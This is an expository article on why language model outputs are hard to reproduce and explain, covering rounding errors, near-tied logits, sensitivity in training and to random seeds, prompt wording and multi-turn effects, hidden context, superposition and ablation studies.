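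In the stable regime, the change is so small that rounding erases it, and the final hidden state is bit-for-bit identical. In the chaotic regime, the change survives, but rounding errors dominate its effect and the result varies erratically. In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and the output responds to it in a regular way. With Llama in FP32, the stable regime ended at a change of about 10⁻¹⁰ for the prompt examined most closely. Using coarser or finer number formats moved the boundaries but did not remove the regimes.

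To see how common the jumps are, the researchers moved the input along a line in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the size of the step. The median ratio was exactly zero for both models because most steps didn't change the output. The mean ratio for Llama on a set of general-knowledge questions was 8.8 million.

That figure is so large because it comes from dividing rare jumps by extremely small steps. The hidden state never moved by more than about 0.015 in total. The gap between the top two logits averaged 0.54, with a reported minimum of 0.50, so for a typical prompt the jumps were far too small to change the next token.

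The outcome was different at a near tie. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted the numbers representing it until the top two logits were almost equal. They then tested a fine grid of points around it, 10⁻¹⁰ apart. At about 16 percent of neighbouring points, a different token ranked first. The boundary between the two tokens formed hundreds of scattered patches instead of a smooth line. The 16 percent figure measures how ragged the boundary is at this artificial tie, not how often such ties occur in ordinary text.

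In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts in BF16 and FP16 with greedy decoding. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, between 49 and 100 percent of prompts produced different texts in the two formats. With TinyLlama, the smallest model, the texts differed for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. At the point where those texts diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two were exactly tied in BF16. The median gap in comparable problems whose texts agreed was 5.9.

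The rounding error accumulated through TinyLlama's 22 layers was no larger at steps where the token changed than at steps where it didn't. This qualifies Islam and colleagues' explanation that instability comes from an "avalanche" inside the network. Some error does reach the logits at almost every step, but it matters mainly when the top tokens' logits are nearly tied.

Du and colleagues tested this by recalculating in FP32 only the last operation, which produces the logits, and only when the gap was below 0.001. This affected about 1 percent of steps. On one type of GPU, the recalculation raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier in the network dominated.

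### Is "chaos" the right word?

Computers can be used to study chaos even though, strictly speaking, a computer can't be chaotic. It has a finite number of possible states, so any fixed rule running on it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. But the number of states is so large that the repetition may never matter in practice. The same limit applies to computer simulations of the weather, which are considered suitable for studying chaos.

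A more serious problem is that tokens are discrete. A Lyapunov exponent describes how an infinitely small difference grows or shrinks, but in greedy decoding a small enough difference changes no token unless the top tokens are exactly tied. The difference between two output texts stays at zero for stretches and occasionally jumps, so there is no steady exponential growth to measure.

Jones (2026) removes this obstacle in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. Instead of choosing one token, the software feeds back an average of all the tokens' representations, weighted by their probabilities. Some recent reasoning methods do something similar. Jones kept the prompt fixed and let the model see only the latest average, so the same rule applied at every step. At some temperatures the model settled into a loop such as "is it is it", and at others it was chaotic, with a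 positive Lyapunov exponent. As the temperature approaches zero, the system turns into greedy decoding, which has finitely many possible values and so must repeat.

In one set of chaotic runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the median exponent was about 0.30 per step. At that rate, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 10⁻² in a little over 100 steps. Jones also ran loops twice in a very precise 64-bit format, changing only how the software grouped them into batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. In BF16, whose rounding errors are much larger, almost all the runs separated within a step or two, whether chaotic or not.

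The distinction matters in practice because extra precision helps little against chaos. FP32 rounds 65,536 times more finely than BF16. If differences grew exponentially at a rate of 0.30 per token, this would delay the separation by only about 37 tokens, and nearly every long answer would still change. Yet in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, FP32 kept nearly all of a reasoning model's answers identical. The comparison is rough, since the 0.30 exponent comes from a different kind of loop, but it suggests that ordinary text generation is better described as a series of near ties, with smaller errors reversing fewer of them.

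It is therefore safer to call a chatbot writing text "sensitive" than "chaotic". Jaca and colleagues have good evidence of sensitivity and of stretching inside the network, but they haven't shown sustained exponential separation. Islam and colleagues use "chaotic" for erratic rounding effects within one forward pass, which differ from chaos over time. They also suggest that these effects explain why teams of AI agents fail on 23 to 31 percent of some tasks, but they didn't test any teams.

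### Are larger models more sensitive?

The evidence doesn't show that a model with more parameters is necessarily more sensitive to perturbations, even though it has more places where one could grow.

Jones examined fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found no simple relationship between a model's size and how chaotic it was. Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at more temperatures than the 7-billion-parameter version on all eight test prompts. But when Jones pushed the models' internal states in a chosen direction, Llama-3.3-70B was chaotic in about a fifth of the settings tested, and the slightly larger Qwen2.5-72B in only a narrow band. Without that push, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models generally damped a change in their input more strongly than smaller ones, though not at every step up in size. The OLMo-2 models did not follow this pattern.

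A different kind of test suggests that larger models are more stable. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) altered input texts, for example by deleting or shuffling words, and measured how often the explanation of the model's output changed. The rate was 0.149 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 0.119 for one with 14 billion and 0.083 for one with 70 billion. These alterations to the text are much larger than rounding errors, and the models differ in more than size, so the result doesn't establish whether larger models are also more stable under rounding. It is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that rounding shifts are about the same size in small and large models.

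### One changed weight in early training

Training starts with a network whose parameters, or weights, are mostly random numbers. At each step, a program measures the network's error, called the loss, on a small batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Each step starts from the result of the last, so an early difference can grow over the rest of training.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a network up to a chosen point, making two copies, and slightly changing the weights of one. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with all other sources of variation removed. Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a small network that sorts pictures into ten categories.

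The researchers compared the two finished copies by mixing their weights in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. If both copies have reached the same solution, the mixtures work about as well as the originals. If the loss rises for mixtures between the two, the copies have reached different solutions, separated by a barrier of higher loss.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect when the researchers applied them 0.5 percent of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large ones produced any barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports a sensitive early phase followed by a much more stable one.

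Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the copies' neurons, in case the barriers appeared only because the copies were the same network with its neurons in a different order. This did not lower the barriers. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose training began with smaller adjustments, but even combining the two did not remove the effect at the very start of training.

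They also found that neither the distance between the copies' weights nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. The name "butterfly effect" therefore fits the outcome, in which a tiny change leads to a different model, better than it fits the way the difference grows.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, was usually far more stable than training from scratch. But with the language models BERT and OLMo, more initial training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.

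### Sensitive moments in language-model training

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to the initial training of language models. Their main model had 77 million parameters and trained for 5,000 steps. At ten points during training, they perturbed a copy of the model by a relative amount of about 10⁻⁵ and continued training both versions on the same data.

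The result depended heavily on the moment. After a perturbation at step 2,000, the two versions disagreed about the most probable next token 35.7 percent of the time after only 200 more steps. They gave different answers to 16.2 percent of benchmark questions, and only 0.8 percent of their greedy texts were identical. A perturbation at step 4,000 had little effect, even after 1,000 further steps:

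| After 1,000 more steps | Perturbed at step 2,000 | Perturbed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token differs | about 27% | 1 to 1.5% |
| Greedy texts identical | 0% | 75% |
| Benchmark answers unchanged | 87% | 99% |

The average loss of the two versions never differed by more than 0.06, even in the sensitive case. Their outputs can still differ because, when two tokens have almost the same probability, a slight shift changes which one comes first but barely changes the loss. Benchmark scores can also miss differences, because newly correct answers and newly wrong ones cancel out, as in Verma's test of prefix caching. On 200 two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, the perturbation at step 2,000 changed 28 answers but left accuracy at exactly 56 percent, so 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right.

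Step 2,000 is 40 percent of the way through this training run, much later than the sensitive phase that Kwok and colleagues found. The studies used different networks, training methods and measures, so they don't directly conflict. Across the ten checkpoints that Liu and colleagues tested, the later separation had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is, but only 0.64 with their own sensitivity score. Much of the difference between step 2,000 and step 4,000 may therefore come from the size of the adjustments.

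The training program also keeps a record of past adjustments, and slightly changing this record had about as much effect as slightly changing the weights. Anyone who wants to resume a training run exactly must therefore save that record along with the model.

The effect was much smaller when the researchers trained OLMo-1B, an already trained model with about 1.5 billion parameters, for another 2,000 steps. The two versions disagreed on 2.3 percent of next tokens, and about 64 percent of their greedy texts matched. The effect might have been smaller because the model was larger or because it had already been trained, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

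Liu and colleagues suppressed the differences by making smaller, steadier adjustments at sensitive moments. In the small model, disagreement over the next token fell from 35.7 to 0.83 percent, and 88.3 percent of greedy texts matched. But the model learned less well. Its loss rose from 3.92 to 4.03, which means about 12 percent more uncertainty about each token. Choosing the moments by a simpler measure, the size of the error signal, reduced token disagreement just as well, though fewer whole texts matched.

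### The same recipe with a different seed

Repeated training runs normally differ by much more than one weight, because the seed determines all the initial weights and the order of the training texts. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied the seed's effect with 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, each with a different seed. Runs of the same size used the same collection of texts and the same settings.

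Average accuracy was very similar across seeds, and the models went through the same phases of learning at about the same times, but their individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5, so on a test with four choices per question, where chance agreement is about 25 percent, two models would give the same answer to roughly five questions in eight.

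The final loss also varies little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five models with 300 million parameters and measured a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed. The figure was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two effects were independent and added up, the combined figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to be sure of such small differences, but the result is what one would expect if almost any disturbance can send training down a different path.

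Some internal properties are stable too. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found that the pattern of similarity between a model's layers was almost identical across three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds and found that an extra training stage helped by a similar amount each time.

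Other properties follow the same general pattern across runs but vary in degree. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine of the 160-million-parameter PolyPythias runs on a task involving a repeated name. Every model did worse than chance for a period, but their lowest accuracies ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 percent. A researcher who studied only one of these models would find the dip but could badly misjudge how far accuracy falls in the others.

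Sometimes even the average performance differs between runs. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight runs differed only in their initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

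Data quality can determine whether such failures occur. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) added noise to the training text and trained four models that differed only in their seed. In two of them, the loss rose sharply and stayed high, while the other two trained successfully. With clean text and the same settings, none of 20 seeds failed at any model size tested. A developer who sees one successful run on noisy data therefore can't assume the same recipe will work again.

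## How much does an answer depend on wording and on the conversation before it?

Rewording a question changes the model's input far more than a rounding error does, even if the meaning stays the same. The effect of a phrase varies with the model, the task and the rest of the prompt, so there are few general rules about that effect.

### Effects that don't add up

Suppose a company tries two changes to a prompt on the same set of questions. One is to phrase the request formally. The other is to include a worked example, a sample question with its solution. These accuracy figures are invented:

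| | Plain wording | Formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 60% | 70% |
| Worked example | 70% | 50% |

Formal wording raises accuracy by 10 points without the example but lowers it by 20 points with the example, so the average effect, a 5-point drop, describes neither case.

This is an interaction effect, in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. If the two improvements simply added up, the formal prompt with the example would score 60 + 10 + 10 = 80 percent. It scores 50 percent, so the interaction is worth minus 30 points:

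(50 − 70) − (70 − 60) = −30

A tester who tried each change separately would see two improvements, combine them, and end up with the worst of the four prompts. Testing every combination avoids this but soon requires many more prompts. With ten yes-or-no choices, trying each change alone takes 11 prompts, while trying every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Components inside a model can interact in the same way.

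Interactions between parts of a prompt may be milder in real use. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested prompts for detecting psychological themes, such as gratitude, in text. Adding worked examples to the worst instruction raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.26. Adding them to the best instruction raised it by 0.06 at most. Part of this difference arises because the instruction that gained 0.06 already scored 0.87 and had little room to improve. The choice of examples also mattered, and many sets lowered the score.

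Politeness has no consistent effect. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that it sometimes helps a model and sometimes makes it less accurate, and that it is hard to predict which will happen on a particular question. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), politeness changed average accuracy by −0.25, −0.15 and +0.20 points under three wordings of the instruction. The direction varies, as in the invented table, but the effects are tiny. Moving the examples out of the descriptions of the answer options mattered more, lowering accuracy by 1.5 to 3.2 points.

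To show that two factors interact, a study has to test for the interaction directly. *Exploring human-SAV interaction using LLMs* (2025) gave the assistant in a self-driving vehicle two styles of prompt, separately and together, and asked people to rate it. More of the ratings rose with the combination than with either style alone, and the study concludes that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Counting the ratings that rose doesn't establish this, because a real effect can be too small to reach statistical significance. The study would have to compare the size of the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. *Green Shielding* (2026), which varies the content, format and tone of prompts, leaves interactions to future work but notes that they might explain some of the effects it observed.

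### How much wording matters

The best-known early measurements come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They left the words of each prompt almost unchanged and varied only its format: the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing, and the numbering style. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B on one task.

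A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 differed by at least 2 points under one format, a different format reversed their order by at least 2 points about 14 percent of the time. Testing with a single format can therefore rank the wrong model higher.

On some tasks, wording affects later models much less. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One asked for the answer, another told the model that it was an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the last asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent. High scores leave little room for variation, but that can't fully explain the stability, because a model with 7 billion parameters also stayed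 between 56.6 and 57.9 percent.

Other tests still find that recent models are sensitive to wording. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. GPT-5 met the requirements of 95.9 percent of the original requests. When each original was grouped with three rewordings, GPT-5 passed all four 90.4 percent of the time. When each group grew to ten, including versions with an added or slightly different requirement, it passed all ten 78.4 percent of the time.

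Some of that fall occurs because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If each version independently had a 95.9 percent chance of success, GPT-5 would pass all ten about 66 percent of the time. Its actual rate was higher, so its failures were concentrated in certain requests. Isolating the effect of wording would also require sending the same prompt ten times and checking how often all ten answers pass.

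Wording seems to matter more in creative work. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, asked ten models to describe an alien creature and counted how many of ten biological features, such as its way of moving, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. They used six wordings of much the same request:

| Wording | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet" | 4.26 | 3.07 |
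| "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" | 6.57 | 4.10 |
| "Imagine a living being that evolved on a planet other than Earth" | 4.50 | 5.07 |
| Range over all six wordings | 3.80 to 6.57 | 2.13 to 5.07 |

All ten models scored higher with "organism" than with the original wording. "Organism" also covers plants and microbes, so the models may have been responding to a real difference in meaning. The effect of rewording also varied by model. Switching from the original wording to "a living being that evolved" raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 2.00 but Claude Opus 5.5's by only 0.24. Each new wording had just ten runs per model, so chance accounts for some of the variation.

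A model's sensitivity to wording also differs from task to task, so no single number can describe it. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) used models in place of the human participants in psychology experiments. DeepSeek V3.2's score varied across three wordings with the same content by 1.3 points in one experiment and 13.3 in another.

### Is the scoring to blame?

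Some of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. If the expected answer is "(B)" and a model replies "The second option is right", a program that looks for the exact characters marks the reply as wrong. A prompt that changes the style of the reply can therefore change the score without changing the answer. Another common method compares the probabilities that the model gives to each listed option, instead of having it write a reply, and those probabilities depend on how the option is written.

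Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points with the older scoring method and 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of the models was also much more consistent with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the older method already recognised equivalent expressions, scores were stable with either method.

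This casts doubt on the largest figures from 2023. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the listed options, and found even wider gaps when they matched the opening characters of the reply. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a related problem in comparisons between languages. Scoring paraphrases of each answer option, as well as the original, narrowed the gap between languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on science questions.

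However, Hua and colleagues' data show that individual answers still depend on the template. Human annotators marked the replies to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. The replies were all correct or all wrong for 73 percent of the questions, while correctness varied with the template for the other 27 percent. On a set of very hard science questions, correctness varied for 48 percent. Average accuracy hides this variation, as it did in Verma's test of prefix caching.

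Rigid scoring therefore explains much of the variation in average scores, but not the variation in single answers. It also can't explain much of what Dong and colleagues found, because their program checks properties such as word count, which don't depend on how the model phrases its answer. Stable averages can reassure a company comparing two models, but for a person who asks one question, whether the answer is correct may depend on how they worded it.

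### Instructions that arrive piece by piece

People often begin with a vague request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how this affects a model's answers. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. In one split word problem, the user first asks how long it will be before a boy is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

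GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the original instruction and, separately, a list of all the pieces at once. They tested 15 models and ran every instruction ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations in total.

With the list, the models scored 95.1 percent as well as with the original instruction, so splitting and rewording lost little information. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, the average score fell by 39 percent. To see why, the researchers separated two quantities:

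- Aptitude is a model's score on an instruction in its better runs (the 90th percentile). It fell by 16 percent.
- Unreliability is the gap between the better and the worse runs (the 90th percentile minus the 10th). It rose by 112 percent.

The models could often still do the task, but their success varied much more from run to run. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. Laban and Hayashi attribute this partly to models proposing a full solution before they have all the facts, then building on it when new facts arrive.

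Turning off sampling by setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 points when the model received complete instructions. In the piecemeal conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30 points even when the simulated user also ran at temperature zero. Rounding still causes some variation at that setting, and the variation has more opportunities to grow over several turns.

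The researchers divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and two turns were enough to make reliability fall sharply. They tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so this result may not hold for other models. The type of task also matters. Translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time caused no clear loss, presumably because each sentence can be translated more or less separately.

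### Do newer models still have this problem?

They do, although the cause of the difficulty has partly changed. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who reveal details gradually but also revise them and switch to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding one. Each conversation ended with the same request as a single-message version, so the same program could check the answers to both. With two changes of each type, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent. Almost all of the nine models lost accuracy on almost every task.

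Revealing a math problem gradually now does little harm on its own. It lowered GPT-5.5's score only from 99 to 96 percent, whereas GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 percent in Laban and Hayashi's experiment on problems from the same collection. The comparison is rough because the older experiment usually split the problem into more pieces. Switching tasks is now the main difficulty, and by itself lowered GPT-5.5's score to 87.5 percent. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98 percent of the time after the user had revealed two details, but only 82 percent of the time after the user had switched tasks twice.

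The result was different when the task was searching for information. Revealing details gradually reduced GPT-5.5's score from 65 to 46 percent, but it scored 57 percent when revisions and switches were also added. The effects of the three kinds of change evidently aren't additive here, though some of the difference may be chance because there were only 100 questions.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models perform worse in multi-turn conversations because communication between user and model is ambiguous, not because the models lack ability. In their view, larger models or better training alone can't fix this. Their program rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions before they reach the model, and recovers much of the lost performance.

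Tack and colleagues' results only partly support this. When the software removed the ambiguity by restating the user's full current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it scored when the request came in a single message. GPT-5.5's small loss of accuracy on mathematics problems revealed gradually also suggests that better models can cope with much of the ambiguity themselves.

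### The exchange as the thing to explain

Each reply becomes part of the input to the next, so early events can determine later ones, which is called path dependence. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation. A user asked for code that grouped data with one method, and a few turns later asked for a different method. The new code had a bug because the model had copied a setting from the earlier code that didn't belong in the new method. When the researchers removed the model's previous answer from the history, the model wrote correct code.

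*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) measured a similar problem in eight-turn conversations in which the user kept adding requirements. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 percent of the programs stopped doing something they had done correctly earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

Huang and colleagues found that 36.4 percent of the user messages in their sample of conversations could be answered without any of the earlier conversation. Replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often maintained or improved the quality of new answers. An explanation of one answer may therefore need only a few earlier messages, though the person explaining it must first identify them.

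The user adapts as well. If u stands for the user's messages and r for the model's replies, the probability of a whole conversation is

P(u₁) × P(r₁ | u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁, r₁) × P(r₂ | u₁, r₁, u₂) × …

The model determines only the factors for r. The others describe what a person would write after reading a particular reply, which can't be learned from the model's parameters. Suppose a chatbot suggests that stress might be causing a user's headache, and the user responds by describing a difficult job. The chatbot's next answer is about stress partly because its first one was. Someone explaining only the second answer could correctly attribute it to the user's message about work without noticing that the chatbot had prompted that message.

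Path dependence also makes it unclear what counts as re-running a conversation. If a user asks for three holiday ideas and then writes "tell me more about the second", that message refers to a different place whenever the second idea changes. A researcher can resend the original messages, which may no longer make sense, or have a person or a simulated user respond to the new replies, which makes it a different conversation.

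### What a saved conversation leaves out

A user who saves the visible conversation has only part of what the model received. To reconstruct the full input, a researcher would also need:

- the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's first message and often doesn't show;
- any memory, meaning notes that the service has kept from the user's earlier conversations;
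- the text of any web pages that the software retrieved, because the pages may since have changed;
- the results of other tools, such as a calculator or a database;
- the history in the form the model received it;
- the settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort, and the exact version of the model.

Software between the user and the model adds much of this material. Schneider describes how, after a request to search the internet, a separate program runs the search and inserts the results into the prompt, along with an instruction to base the answer on them. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that in some systems the software failed to turn a conversation into a good search query, while in others it found the right evidence but the model didn't combine it into a correct answer. A reader who has only the final answer can't tell which of these failures occurred.

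The history a model receives may also differ from what appears on the screen. Huang and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor discard tool results or summarise early messages when a conversation gets long. According to Ku, GPT-5 drops its hidden reasoning before the next turn, Claude Opus 4 carries it forward in encrypted form, and Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps only a summary. Two services could therefore show the same conversation but give their models different inputs.

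Any of these hidden parts can interact with the user's wording. For example, a system prompt that demands short answers might cancel the benefit of asking for a step-by-step solution. A user who can't see the system prompt would conclude that asking for steps doesn't work. Getting exactly the same text requires both a complete record of the input and the hardware and batching details that Verma lists.

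### When the model itself changes

A company that hosts a model can replace it at any time, sometimes without changing the model's name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) and found that performance on some tasks had changed substantially. Those models are now several generations old, but *Belief-State Engine* notes that unannounced updates still affect hosted models.

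If a researcher tests one prompt in January and another in June, any improvement may come from the new prompt or from an update to the model. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), a study of AI tools that classify mathematics exercises, separated these effects by running its original prompt at two different times and a new prompt with worked examples only at the later time. Comparing the two runs of the original prompt shows how the tools changed, and comparing the two prompts at the later time shows what the examples did.

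An update can also change which wording works best. A prompt that a company carefully tested on the old version may do worse than a plain one on the new version. Fixed, dated versions prevent this for as long as the model's provider offers them. Once the provider withdraws a version, nobody outside it can run that model again, however complete their records are. If a model's parameters are public, anyone who has a copy can keep testing it.

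## Why is a model with billions of parameters hard to explain when every parameter is known?

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and read all 405 billion of its parameters. With enough hardware, an engineer can also make an exact record of every multiplication behind an answer, but the record would explain almost nothing to a person. Someone who read one parameter per second without a break would need nearly 13,000 years to read the parameters used to compute a single token.

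Reading every parameter would do little to explain the model. A typical parameter might be 0.0173. The model multiplies some number by it and adds the product to a long sum, and neither the number nor the sum stands for anything a person would recognise. In ordinary software, a programmer chose each step for a reason. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that the designers of a neural network specify how it learns, but not what it learns. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what calculations training has produced.

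### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is a single number that the network calculates from many others. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret individually. Some do have a clear role, such as the ones researchers found in the 2010s that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Barez and colleagues trace the idea behind polysemanticity to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread one concept across many neurons.

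*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic study, showed in very small networks one reason a model is hard to explain even when every parameter is known. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Here a dimension is one number in the list that describes the network's current state, and a feature is a direction in the space of all such lists.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the problem with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others. The amount of red in any arrow is its length multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the red arrow, and green and blue are measured the same way. Pure red gives 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. If the network changes negative values to zero, it recovers red perfectly.

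Adding the red and green arrows gives 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. The network still identifies the right colours, but at half strength. With all three colours, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

The small networks used to study superposition follow the same steps. If f is the list of feature strengths and the columns of a matrix W are the features' directions, the network stores x = Wf and recovers

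f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

ReLU changes negative numbers to zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls WᵀW the interference matrix because its off-diagonal entries show how much each feature disturbs each of the others. In the colour example, those entries are all −0.5.

A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√d. In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, which has 1,536 dimensions, this is about 0.026, so the angle is within 1.5 degrees of perpendicular. A standard probability argument shows that more than four million directions fit into 1,536 dimensions if each pair may be up to 12 degrees from perpendicular.

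Each active feature still slightly disturbs the others. If 20 features with random directions are active at full strength, the combined error in measuring another feature is typically about √(20/1536), or 0.11. With 500 active, the error is 0.57, more than half the size of a real signal. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), if one linear calculation must be able to recover all of a layer's features, the layer's width has to grow almost with the square of the number active at once.

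A neuron's value can therefore mix small contributions from thousands of features, and a parameter attached to that neuron affects all of them. It is less certain how closely large models follow this picture. The Anthropic study called it very unclear which of its findings from toy networks would generalise, and later work has found some features with more complicated shapes than a single direction.

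### When removing a part changes nothing

Even a perfect list of a model's features wouldn't show how they work together. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion groups of four. Most of these groups probably don't interact in important ways, but a researcher can't tell in advance which ones do.

The usual way to find out what a component does is ablation. Suppose a model can complete a task if either component A or component B is working:

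| Components removed | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| A | 0% |
| B | 0% |
| A and B | 100% |

A researcher who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, because removing either alone lowers the score by 0 points. Removing both lowers it by 100, so the interaction between them is worth 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 points, which is all of the behaviour. If a third component could also do the job, removing any two would have no effect.

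*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two components that push the output in opposite directions. Removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both does not.

Backups like A and B exist in real models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-2 small, a closely studied model from 2019. Each of its attention layers has several heads, which draw on earlier tokens independently. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output.

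The right name's logit was normally 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

To find such backups without testing every combination, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect with and without the three main heads in place, then ranked the heads by how much their effect had grown. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed the main three and held the highest-ranked heads at their normal output, the margin fell sharply, which showed that those heads were doing the repair.

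*The Hydra Effect* (2023) also found this effect in a model trained without randomly switching parts off, so training with missing parts can't be the explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across model sizes and families, though the repair was usually incomplete.

Models differ in how much a behavior depends on several components acting together. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied attention heads that make a model answer from general knowledge when a picture contradicts it. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5 percent of those cases, removing any one of them alone would not have. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 percent, and one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

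### Backups or counterweights?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a backup attention head, which seems to switch on when the main head fails, was already working against the main head, and that removing the main head releases it.

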